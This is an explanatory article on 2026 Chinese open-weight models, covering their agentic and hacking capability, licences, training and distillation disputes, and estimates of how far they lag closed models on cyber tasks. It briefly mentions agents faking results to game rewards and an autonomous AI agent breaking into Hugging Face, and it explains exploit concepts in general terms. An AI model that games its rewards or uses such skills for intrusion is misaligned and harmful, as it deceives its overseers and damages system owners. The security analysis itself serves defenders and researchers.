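# Open-weight AI models with near-frontier agentic capability and their consequences for security

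## Open weights, closed models and AI agents

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. The most capable models have usually been closed, but in 2026 several Chinese companies published models that came close to them, especially at long computer tasks done with little supervision. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Moonshot published the model's weights about two weeks later.

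Much of that computer work is programming, and a system that can repair programs can also help someone break into them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking tasks. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban abusers or withdraw the model.

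### What a download contains

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the model can predict and generate text. The weights contain much of what the model has learned. Publishing the weights means putting a file on the internet, usually on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

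Kimi K3, the model that K3.1 Pro builds on, takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Moonshot stores most of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters in four bits (half a byte) each, which accounts for about 1.4 terabytes. The release also includes configuration files and the code for running the model. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot also published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running agents at scale.

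Publishing a model's weights does not make it open-source in the programmer's sense. Open-source software includes the code people wrote, so a reader can trace why the program does what it does. Training produces a model's weights, and someone who downloads them may learn little about the data or methods used. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published the weights of GLM-5.2 but not its training data or the methods specific to it, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Researchers still argue over how much a developer must disclose about training to call a model open source.

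James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that this opacity should make organisations cautious, since a model might "phone home" with their data. Model weights are numbers and cannot open a network connection by themselves, but the code around them can. The loading instructions on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for K3 include a setting that lets code bundled with the model run on the user's machine. The worry is therefore reasonable, but it applies mainly to that code and to whatever network access the user grants, and an organisation can inspect or block both.

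Users do not have to download an open-weight model to use it. On the day the K3 weights came out, seven providers were already selling access to the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Because such a host runs the model, it can log requests or close a customer's account, much as the provider of a closed model can. Only self-hosting, on hardware that the user owns or rents, removes the intermediary.

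### How a model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when other software, called a harness, connects it to tools and calls it repeatedly. Suppose a user wants a failing program fixed. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as one for reading files and one for running commands. The model responds with a tool call, which names a tool and the inputs for it. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the transcript and sends the transcript back to the model. The model may then make another call, such as opening a second file, changing a line or running the tests again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the run uses up its budget.

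The transcript serves as the model's working memory. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of the model, the software calling K3 must send back each earlier message in full, including its reasoning and tool calls. K3 can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but a long job can fill that space, so the software may compress older material. In one web-research test, Moonshot compressed the transcript whenever it reached 300,000 tokens. K3 scored 91.2 with this compression and 90.4 with the full window and no compression.

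Harnesses affect scores, though not always by much. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on a test of command-line work in one harness and 82.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, according to Z.ai figures collected in SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. K3 scored 73.7 on Moonshot's own coding benchmark in Claude Code and 72.9 in Moonshot's harness. A capable open-weight model does not seem to depend on its maker's harness, and anyone who downloads the weights can pair them with any harness.

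Long tasks are hard for AI agents because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 300 steps is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If it notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, the fatal error rate falls to 0.1% per step and its chance of finishing rises to about 74%. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why recovering from mistakes matters much more on a long task than on a short one.

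Jobs of that length are realistic. In *Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI advertised that an earlier open-weight model could use tools stably over 200 to 300 consecutive calls. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 specifically on long jobs such as complex debugging, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, judged that it crossed a threshold he had been watching for. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes an agent recovering from a failed approach. Over 167 assignments, K3.1 Pro built and refined a controller for a simulated human body, which went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds. When changes to the reward signal failed to improve the arm movements, the agent stopped adjusting it and ran experiments on the simulator. The developer chose this example because it went well, so it shows what the model can do but not how often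 it succeeds.

Recovery also makes security tests harder to interpret. AISI cautions that when a model stalls partway through a simulated attack, evaluators can't tell from the record alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

### Flaws, exploits and dual use

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner never intended. For example, a program might reserve memory for a 20-letter name but never check the name's length. A visitor who types 500 letters will then overwrite whatever the program keeps next to that space. The missing check is the vulnerability, and an input that takes advantage of it is an exploit. A crude exploit merely crashes the program, but a skilled attacker may be able to choose the extra letters so that the computer treats them as instructions. This gives the attacker arbitrary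 code execution, the ability to run any code on the target. A patch corrects the program so that it checks the length first, but it protects only those who install it.

CyberGym and ExploitBench, two tests that often come up in debates about open-weight models, cover different stages of this path. In CyberGym, a model gets a program's source code and must find a vulnerability and confirm it by triggering the fault. ExploitBench goes further, grading progress across 16 capabilities that range from reaching the vulnerable code to arbitrary code execution, according to TechInformed.

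Repairing software and attacking it share most of their early steps, so security specialists call the skills involved dual-use. A programmer fixing the name field has to read the code, guess where it goes wrong, and build an input that makes it fail in order to test the repair. An attacker does the same, but then tries to use the failure to gain control of the program instead of adding the missing check.

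Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on added tasks that rewarded it for finding security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article. In Z.ai's tests, the CyberGym score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%, and the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, a larger gain than the company had intended. These results are decent evidence that training a model to find flaws also makes it better at exploiting them, but weaker evidence that ordinary coding practice would have had the same effect, since the training mix included security work from the start.

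Z.ai also reported that the model, working with Chinese security teams, found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, the oldest dating from 1981. The projects' maintainers can use this list to fix their software, but an attacker who produced the same list first could use it to choose targets.

### The models and their licences

The table lists the open-weight models most relevant here, followed by closed models for comparison. The developers of the open-weight models are all Chinese. "Active" parameters are those the model uses to process a given token. K3, for instance, consists largely of 896 blocks called experts and selects 16 of them for each token.

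| Model | Developer | First available | Weights published | Parameters (total / active) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | about April 2026 | by July 2026 | 1.6 trillion / — | — |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 753 billion / 40 billion | MIT |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Kimi K3 License |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 753 billion / 40 billion | GLM-5.3 licence |
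| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | by 5 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | closed | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | closed | — | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | closed | — | — |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | closed | — | — |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | by mid-June 2026 | closed | — | — |

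The month given for V4-Pro is inferred from AISI, which places it five months after Opus 4.5; its size comes from the Shepparton News. Z.ai gave paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2 three days before releasing the weights. The newsletter Interconnected dates K3's debut to 16 July, while Scientific American gives 17 July. Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights three days before its deadline, according to *GLM-5.3*, an account of the release by the Italian technology firm noze. Moonshot promised the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November.

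The list is also less varied than it looks. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. In both cases the developer started from weights that were already public, so another organisation with enough computing power and skill could have done the same.

The licences differ more than the term "open-weight" suggests. GLM-5.2 has the MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. K3 has its own licence, which several early accounts misidentified. Noqta's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Launch on Hugging Face* (2026) announced a "Modified MIT license", and NVIDIA's page for the model also names one. These accounts probably confused it with the licence for Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence with one added paragraph about branding.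 The K3 licence no longer uses that name, as Willison pointed out, and its terms go further than K2's.

Under the Kimi K3 License anyone may use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model free of charge, with two commercial conditions:

- A company that sells access to language models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, if it and its affiliates together took in more than 20 million dollars over any twelve months. The threshold counts all their revenue, not just what K3 brings in, and Interconnected called it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform exceeds it.
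- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Neither condition covers purely internal use, or use through Moonshot and its certified partners.

These terms protect Moonshot's income but do very little to prevent misuse. The only clause on conduct requires users to obey applicable law, which an attacker is already breaking, and the paperwork requirements apply to large hosts. The GLM-5.3 licence comes closer to a security measure. It follows the MIT text almost word for word, but requires model hosts with more than 10 billion dollars in annual revenue to pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Nearly everyone is exempt from this review, including any small group running the model on its own machines.

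### What openness offers

Private hosting is probably the benefit that matters most to security teams, because their data can stay on their own systems. In July 2026 Hugging Face had to analyse a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. Jeff Boudier (2026) recounts in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that its first attempt, which relied on frontier models behind commercial interfaces, failed. The company then reconstructed the attack with GLM-5.2, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this account because its business is hosting open models, but investigators do have to give a model large amounts of genuine attack material.

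Users can also adapt an open-weight model to their own task. noze found that within about a week of the GLM-5.3 release, outside developers had posted several compressed versions for smaller machines. A model's maker cannot alter or retire a copy that someone has downloaded. By contrast, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after the US government restricted who could use it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the suspension.

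Cost is a less consistent advantage of open-weight models. At the developers' list prices, one long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at the same price per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

Open-weight models give researchers access to model internals, which closed services rarely provide. Some safety research needs direct access to the weights, including some of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team.

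## How abilities of closed models reach open ones

An open-weight developer can catch up with a closed model by training its own model well, or by training it on text generated by the closed model. The difference matters for security because a company that runs a closed model can try to stop others from collecting its outputs, but it cannot stop a rival from learning to write good training tasks. Z.ai and Moonshot AI describe their own training at length in technical reports. Most evidence that Chinese developers copied closed models comes from their accusers, though Reuters has added a large set of Chinese documents.

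### Learning from tasks a program can check

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge and some programming ability. Much of its skill as an agent comes later, from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Programming suits this method because tests can check whether a fix works without a person reading each attempt.

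The GLM-5 Team, from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and Tsinghua University, explains the arithmetic in *GLM-5* (2026). In reasoning training the model makes 32 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns one of two rewards, say 1 for success and 0 for failure. The "advantage" of attempt i is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

`A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)`

If 8 of the 32 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers it for the tokens in the failed ones.

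If all 32 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing, so the choice of problems matters. Z.ai reports that it picked maths and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models", such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, could solve. Closed models therefore helped to train GLM-5, though at this step only as a filter. Whether GPT-5.2 can solve a problem is about one bit of information, far less than a worked solution contains.

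Z.ai used more than 10,000 real software-engineering tasks for agent training, along with terminal tasks and multi-step web searches. Attempts at these tasks vary greatly in length, and expensive processors sit idle if the system waits for the slowest. Z.ai therefore separated the machines that generate attempts from those that update the model. As a result, some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model, so the training formula limits the influence of tokens whose probability has since shifted too far.

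Moonshot used 51.2 million sandboxes to train and evaluate K3, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a close reading of Moonshot's 47-page report. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine where the agent can run commands without affecting anything else. A sandbox can spend about 98% of the time waiting for the model to produce its next step, so Moonshot built software that saves a sandbox's state in 133 milliseconds and resumes it in 49. Moonshot also varied the harness, with configurations that reproduce Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as well as its own. That probably explains why K3 scores about as well in Claude Code as in Moonshot's harness.

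Reinforcement learning rewards a model for taking shortcuts as readily as for doing the task properly, and both companies had to guard against this. In K3's web-development tasks, a project that fails to build or fakes its result gets no reward.

### Making long tasks affordable

Both developers also changed the network itself so that they could afford to train on long tasks.

| | GLM-5 | Kimi K3 |
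|---|---|---|
| Parameters (total / active) | 744 billion / 40 billion | 2.78 trillion / 104 billion |
| Growth of the context window in training | 4,000 to 200,000 tokens | 8,000 to 1 million tokens |
| Handling of earlier text | selects the most relevant tokens | fixed-size memory in 69 of 93 layers |
| Reinforcement learning | reasoning, then agent tasks, then general use | nine separate models |
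| Last stage | distillation from its own earlier versions | distillation from the nine models |

In a mixture-of-experts design, each token passes through only a few of the network's blocks, so the number of active parameters largely determines how much computation is needed. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, training GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^24 operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed almost 19 times as many.

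Long transcripts also take a lot of computation to process. Standard attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text, compares each new token with every token before it, so doubling the transcript's length roughly quadruples the computation. GLM-5 uses a method from DeepSeek that selects which earlier tokens to compare, and Z.ai estimates that this cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long inputs. GLM-5.2 later extended the context window to a million tokens, according to *GLM-5.2-FP8*, Z.ai's page for the model.

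K3's fixed-size memory saves more space but cannot always recall an exact detail from far back, so 24 of the model's 93 layers keep a record of every token. Based on figures in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a million-token transcript takes about 28 gigabytes of memory, compared with 107 if every layer kept such a record. Savings like these helped Moonshot run million-token reinforcement learning on a few hundred processors.

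### What the reports leave out

A competent laboratory could learn most of the training method from these documents, but it could not repeat the training exactly. Z.ai gives token counts, batch sizes and formulas, and names some public sources of problems, such as the programming-contest site Codeforces, but other problems came from internal collections and outside annotation firms. The model card for GLM-5.3 cites the same February report, published six months before that model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai has not disclosed the data that made GLM-5.3 different.

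Moonshot published more code but held back some parts needed for training. Its attention software includes the forward pass, which produces an output, but not the backward pass, which computes how the weights should change. It released the sandbox software without the reinforcement-learning code that drove it.

The general approach has spread anyway. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 takes its compressed attention record from DeepSeek and improves on DeepSeek's way of balancing work between experts. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes separate agentic and reasoning teachers, trained much as Moonshot trained its nine models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers also build products on Chinese open models. Because these methods are so widely shared, similar abilities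 in two models are weak evidence that one developer copied the other's outputs.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version a developer sends the teacher a set of prompts x, saves the responses y, and trains the student to minimise this sum:

`L = Σ_(x,y) Σ_t −log p_student(y_t | x, y_<t)`

Here y_t is one token of the teacher's response, y_<t is everything before it, and p_student is the probability the student assigns to y_t. If a response has three tokens and the student assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, their contributions to the loss are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, so the third token accounts for most of the loss. Training raises all three probabilities.

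The formula doesn't include the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher's saved text is enough, and anyone with an ordinary account can collect it without access to the teacher's weights. The developer can also discard poor responses before training, for example by keeping only programs that pass their tests.

The distillation in the GLM-5 and K3 reports works differently. The student writes the response itself, and the teacher's probabilities serve to score each token. In GLM-5 this score takes the place of the advantage:

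`A_t = log [ p_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) / p_student(y_t | x, y_<t) ]`

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is about 1.1 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is about −1.4. K3 uses a capped version of the same ratio, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant that compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

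This version requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. A developer can easily get these from its own models, but closed services generally do not supply them. Z.ai used earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers to restore skills that later training had eroded. Moonshot used nine of its own models, one for each combination of three kinds of work (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. The developers' use of "distillation" in these reports is therefore not an admission that they copied a closed model.

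### What copied text can transfer

Text from a strong agent contains a lot of skill that another model can learn by imitation, such as how to divide up a job or what to try after a failed test. Imitation can also make reinforcement learning possible where it would otherwise stall. If a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts, a group of 32 attempts has about a 3% chance of containing any success. If imitation first raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to about 81%, and reinforcement learning can then improve the model further. A fairly small amount of copied text could therefore help a model more than its volume suggests.

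Copying also has weaknesses. The student trains only on situations that the teacher reached, but on a long task it will soon make a mistake the teacher would have avoided and have to continue from a position its training never covered. Letting the student write the text, as Z.ai and Moonshot do with their own teachers, addresses this problem. The student also cannot copy what the teacher never shows, and closed services refuse some requests and often hide the full reasoning. Plain imitation pulls the student towards the teacher's level but does little to take it further. Selecting the best responses or adding reinforcement learning can help it exceed that level.

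### The dispute over copying

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The accusation concerns how much text the companies collected and does not establish how much of any model's ability came from that text.

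White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had already made the more specific accusation that Moonshot used the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable to train K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article gives no evidence from Kratsios but offers its own argument for the claim. K3 does well on general tests but much worse at developing exploits. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% with their system-level safeguards off. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's outputs would contain little on the subject. A model trained on them could therefore learn to program like Claude without becoming as good at exploiting flaws.

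Moonshot's test notes support the first half of this argument. When it launched K3, Moonshot wrote that 10% of the tasks in its in-house coding benchmark triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber guard. Anyone collecting outputs on such tasks would have had gaps in the data. The notes also confirm that Moonshot ran Fable 5 on at least one benchmark, but developers routinely test rivals' models, so this is not evidence of how K3 was trained.

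The second half is weaker, because a model can be good at general work and poor at exploits without having copied another model. Claude Opus 4.8 trails GPT-5.6 Sol by only about three points on Artificial Analysis' general index. But on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit tasks, Opus solved 120 within six hours and Sol solved 293, according to Z.ai's model card. K3 solved 70. K3's profile is equally consistent with learning from Claude's permitted outputs and with heavy training on programming but little on exploits.

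There is less evidence that GLM-5.2 was distilled from closed models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that researchers at Graphistry, a company that tested the model on security investigations, said it may be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". The article gives no evidence for this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Even a close resemblance in style would prove little, since the web now contains a lot of text from closed models, which any developer may pick up by accident.

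The best public evidence that distillation is widespread comes from Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output to train Chinese ones. This evidence is hard to dismiss because it comes from the organisations' own records. But the records cover many Chinese entities and do not show how Moonshot or Z.ai made a particular model.

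Chinese officials reportedly replied in talks in July that distillation is a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, which also makes Graphistry's choice of words questionable. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, and those terms apply however common the technique is. American companies that build on Chinese open models, by contrast, usually have a licence that allows it.

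In interviews with Reuters, an unnamed US official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The technical reports support the second view. Z.ai and Moonshot document large training programmes of their own, and copying cannot easily explain why GLM-5.3 scored higher at finding vulnerabilities than every closed model in Z.ai's comparison. The reports do not rule out the use of copied text at an earlier stage, where a small amount might have had a large effect. Settling the question would require the developers' training data or the American companies' account records.

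### The claims about banned chips

According to The Decoder, Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which fall under US export controls. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) says that in July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. Alleging access is different from alleging use, and access could mean owning the chips or renting time on machines abroad.

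Public technical evidence does not settle the question. Moonshot AI mentions the H20, an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, for some of K3's benchmark tests, but its launch post does not name the chips that trained the model. Its published attention software requires Nvidia's Hopper generation or newer, which is consistent with both the H20, a Hopper chip, and the later-generation GB300. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of computing power, but a company with some smuggled or rented chips could also run short.

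K3's quality is not proof either. Moonshot estimates that K3 reaches the same prediction error as Kimi K2 with 2.5 times less computation, so some of the improvement came from better design. Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to run on seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend, but this does not establish which chips trained it.

Distillation can save a developer some of the computation needed to find good solutions by trial and error, because the developer can train on text copied from another model. Reuters noted that distillation could therefore undercut American limits on chip sales. A developer may both distill and evade those limits, but evidence for one accusation is not evidence for the other.

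### Hacking skill as a by-product

A developer can improve a model's hacking skill unintentionally and without copying another model. GLM-5's training data included about ten million pairs that link a reported software problem to a proposed code change, roughly 160 billion tokens after filtering. Some of those problems are almost certainly security flaws, so a model that learns to predict the fix also learns what the flaw looked like. Reinforcement learning then rewards skills needed to find vulnerabilities, such as running unfamiliar code and working out why it crashed.

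K3 was much weaker at exploitation, which takes additional skill. Moonshot AI reported that K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software but failed to produce a working exploit in 75% of tests that involved gaining higher privileges on an operating system. Some of its failures were specific to security, such as choosing a poor strategy against the system's defences. Others, such as getting stuck in unproductive debugging or submitting work without checking it properly, would spoil any long programming job. Ordinary coding training should reduce these general failures and, as a side effect, improve exploitation.

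GLM-5.3 is a different case because Z.ai deliberately trained it on security tasks. The model practised them in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had agents build some. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the attempts. Its verdict counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. If this works well, producing training tasks takes much less human labour, and other developers can expand their supply in the same way.

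Z.ai nevertheless calls the model's cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 was not a dedicated security model and that the skill appeared as Z.ai expanded its reinforcement learning. The accounts are consistent if Z.ai meant to teach the model to find flaws and was surprised by how well it learned to exploit them. In that case, "emergent" fairly describes part of the model's skill at exploiting flaws but is misleading about its skill at finding them.

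GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, but GLM-5.2 solved 39 ExploitGym tasks within six hours, while GLM-5.3 solved 130. Z.ai also expanded its ordinary coding tasks between the two versions, and the score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. The ExploitGym gain could therefore come from the security tasks, better programming, or both.

According to Constantin, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 81% on an in-house exploit test after the company removed cyberattack material from its training. A version trained with that material scored 90.5%, and K3 scored 33.3%, so about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 remained without it. The filter may have missed some material, and the figures are Moonshot's own, but they suggest that general training can produce most of a large gain in exploit skill.

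## Measuring how far open models lag

The gap between open-weight and closed models matters to security mostly as a length of time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before an open-weight model catches up. Researchers have to convert test scores into months to estimate this lag, and their published estimates range from three to ten months.

### From scores to months

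The basic way to measure the lag is to test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did equally well, and subtract the closed model's release date from the open model's. It has to be the earliest because later closed models usually do at least as well, and choosing one of those would make the lag look too short.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in the first half of June. Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October and had published the weights by 5 November. The lag is therefore about four and a half months measured to the customer launch, or about five months measured to the release of the weights.

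The choice of closed model can affect the measured lag more. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Mythos 5 improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks over April's Mythos Preview, and some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Preview on a number of them. AISI's December comparison used Mythos 5. If GPT-5.5, an earlier model, could have done as well on the new ranges, the lag would be measured from GPT-5.5 and would be longer.

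| Closed model used as the match | Lag to K3.1 Pro's service | Lag to K3.1 Pro's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (first half of June 2026) | about 4.5 months | about 5 months |
| GPT-5.5 (23 April 2026), if it would have scored as well | 6 months | about 6.5 months |

Which dates to use for measuring the lag depends on the question. The date Moonshot made its model available as a service shows how quickly it caught up. The date it released the weights matters more for misuse, because Moonshot controlled access until then. Defenders' preparation time starts only when they get access to the closed model, which may be later than its announcement if the developer restricts who can use it.

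Testing also takes time. AISI published its comparison on 8 December, about a month after the K3.1 Pro weights came out. Defenders therefore learn the length of a lag only after it has ended, and have to guess how long the next one will be.

### CAISI's ability scale

A single test is weak evidence that two models are equally capable, and few models have been run on all the same tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, addresses both problems with item response theory, a method from exam research. It can compare students who took different exams, as long as the exams and students overlap enough.

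In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, written here as b. The chance P that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

`P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(θ − b)/400))`

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Every extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

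Suppose one model solves a task half the time, so its odds of success are 1. A model 200 points ahead has odds of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, and solves the task about 76% of the time. A 400-point lead raises the odds to 10 and the chance of success to about 91%. On a harder task that the first model solves 10% of the time, a model 400 points ahead would succeed about 53% of the time. Chess ratings use the same curve.

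CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit a table of how each model did on each task. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, so a model with a middling score on hard tasks can rank above one with a high score on easy tasks. The overall scale uses 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber tasks. The method can also estimate missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4-Pro on only part of one hacking benchmark and inferred a score of 32% on the whole benchmark.

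GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and the GLM-5.2 weights followed on 16 June. The lag was therefore about six months overall and a little over four months on cyber tasks.

CAISI chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well, but it assumes that a single ability explains a model's results on every task. Kimi K3 does not fit this assumption well. It found previously unknown flaws in real software, yet NIST reported that it never achieved arbitrary code execution in 41 exploit tasks. The rating of such an uneven model depends heavily on how many exploit tasks the evaluators include.

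### AISI's narrow tasks

AISI's July analysis compared models' average success on 70 short hacking tasks. The tasks cover vulnerability research and exploitation, web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). AISI grades them by the experience a person would need to solve them.

| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little security experience | 18 |
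| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | more than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The 70 tasks come from a suite of 96, and AISI used the smaller set so it could include older results. The matches stayed the same when AISI ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, so they do not seem to depend on the smaller set or its tighter budget. The match at expert level is less certain than the others because that level has eight tasks, so each one is worth 12.5 percentage points.

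On longer attacks in cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months combines two results for this one model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the frontier when it came out, so DeepSeek lagged by more than seven months on long attacks.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. But they are closer to a real attack, so defenders have reason to give the seven-month figure some weight.

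### Why the estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI estimates the lag in general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at three months on average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the lag at four months for models since January 2026. On a separate cyber index, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an estimate that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates to 16 October 2026.

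| Published | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | general | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | general | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI, for models released January to September 2025 | cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, mainly for GLM-5.2 | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 months |
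| July 2026 | CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry, for GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | AISI, for K3.1 Pro | cyber | about 5 months |

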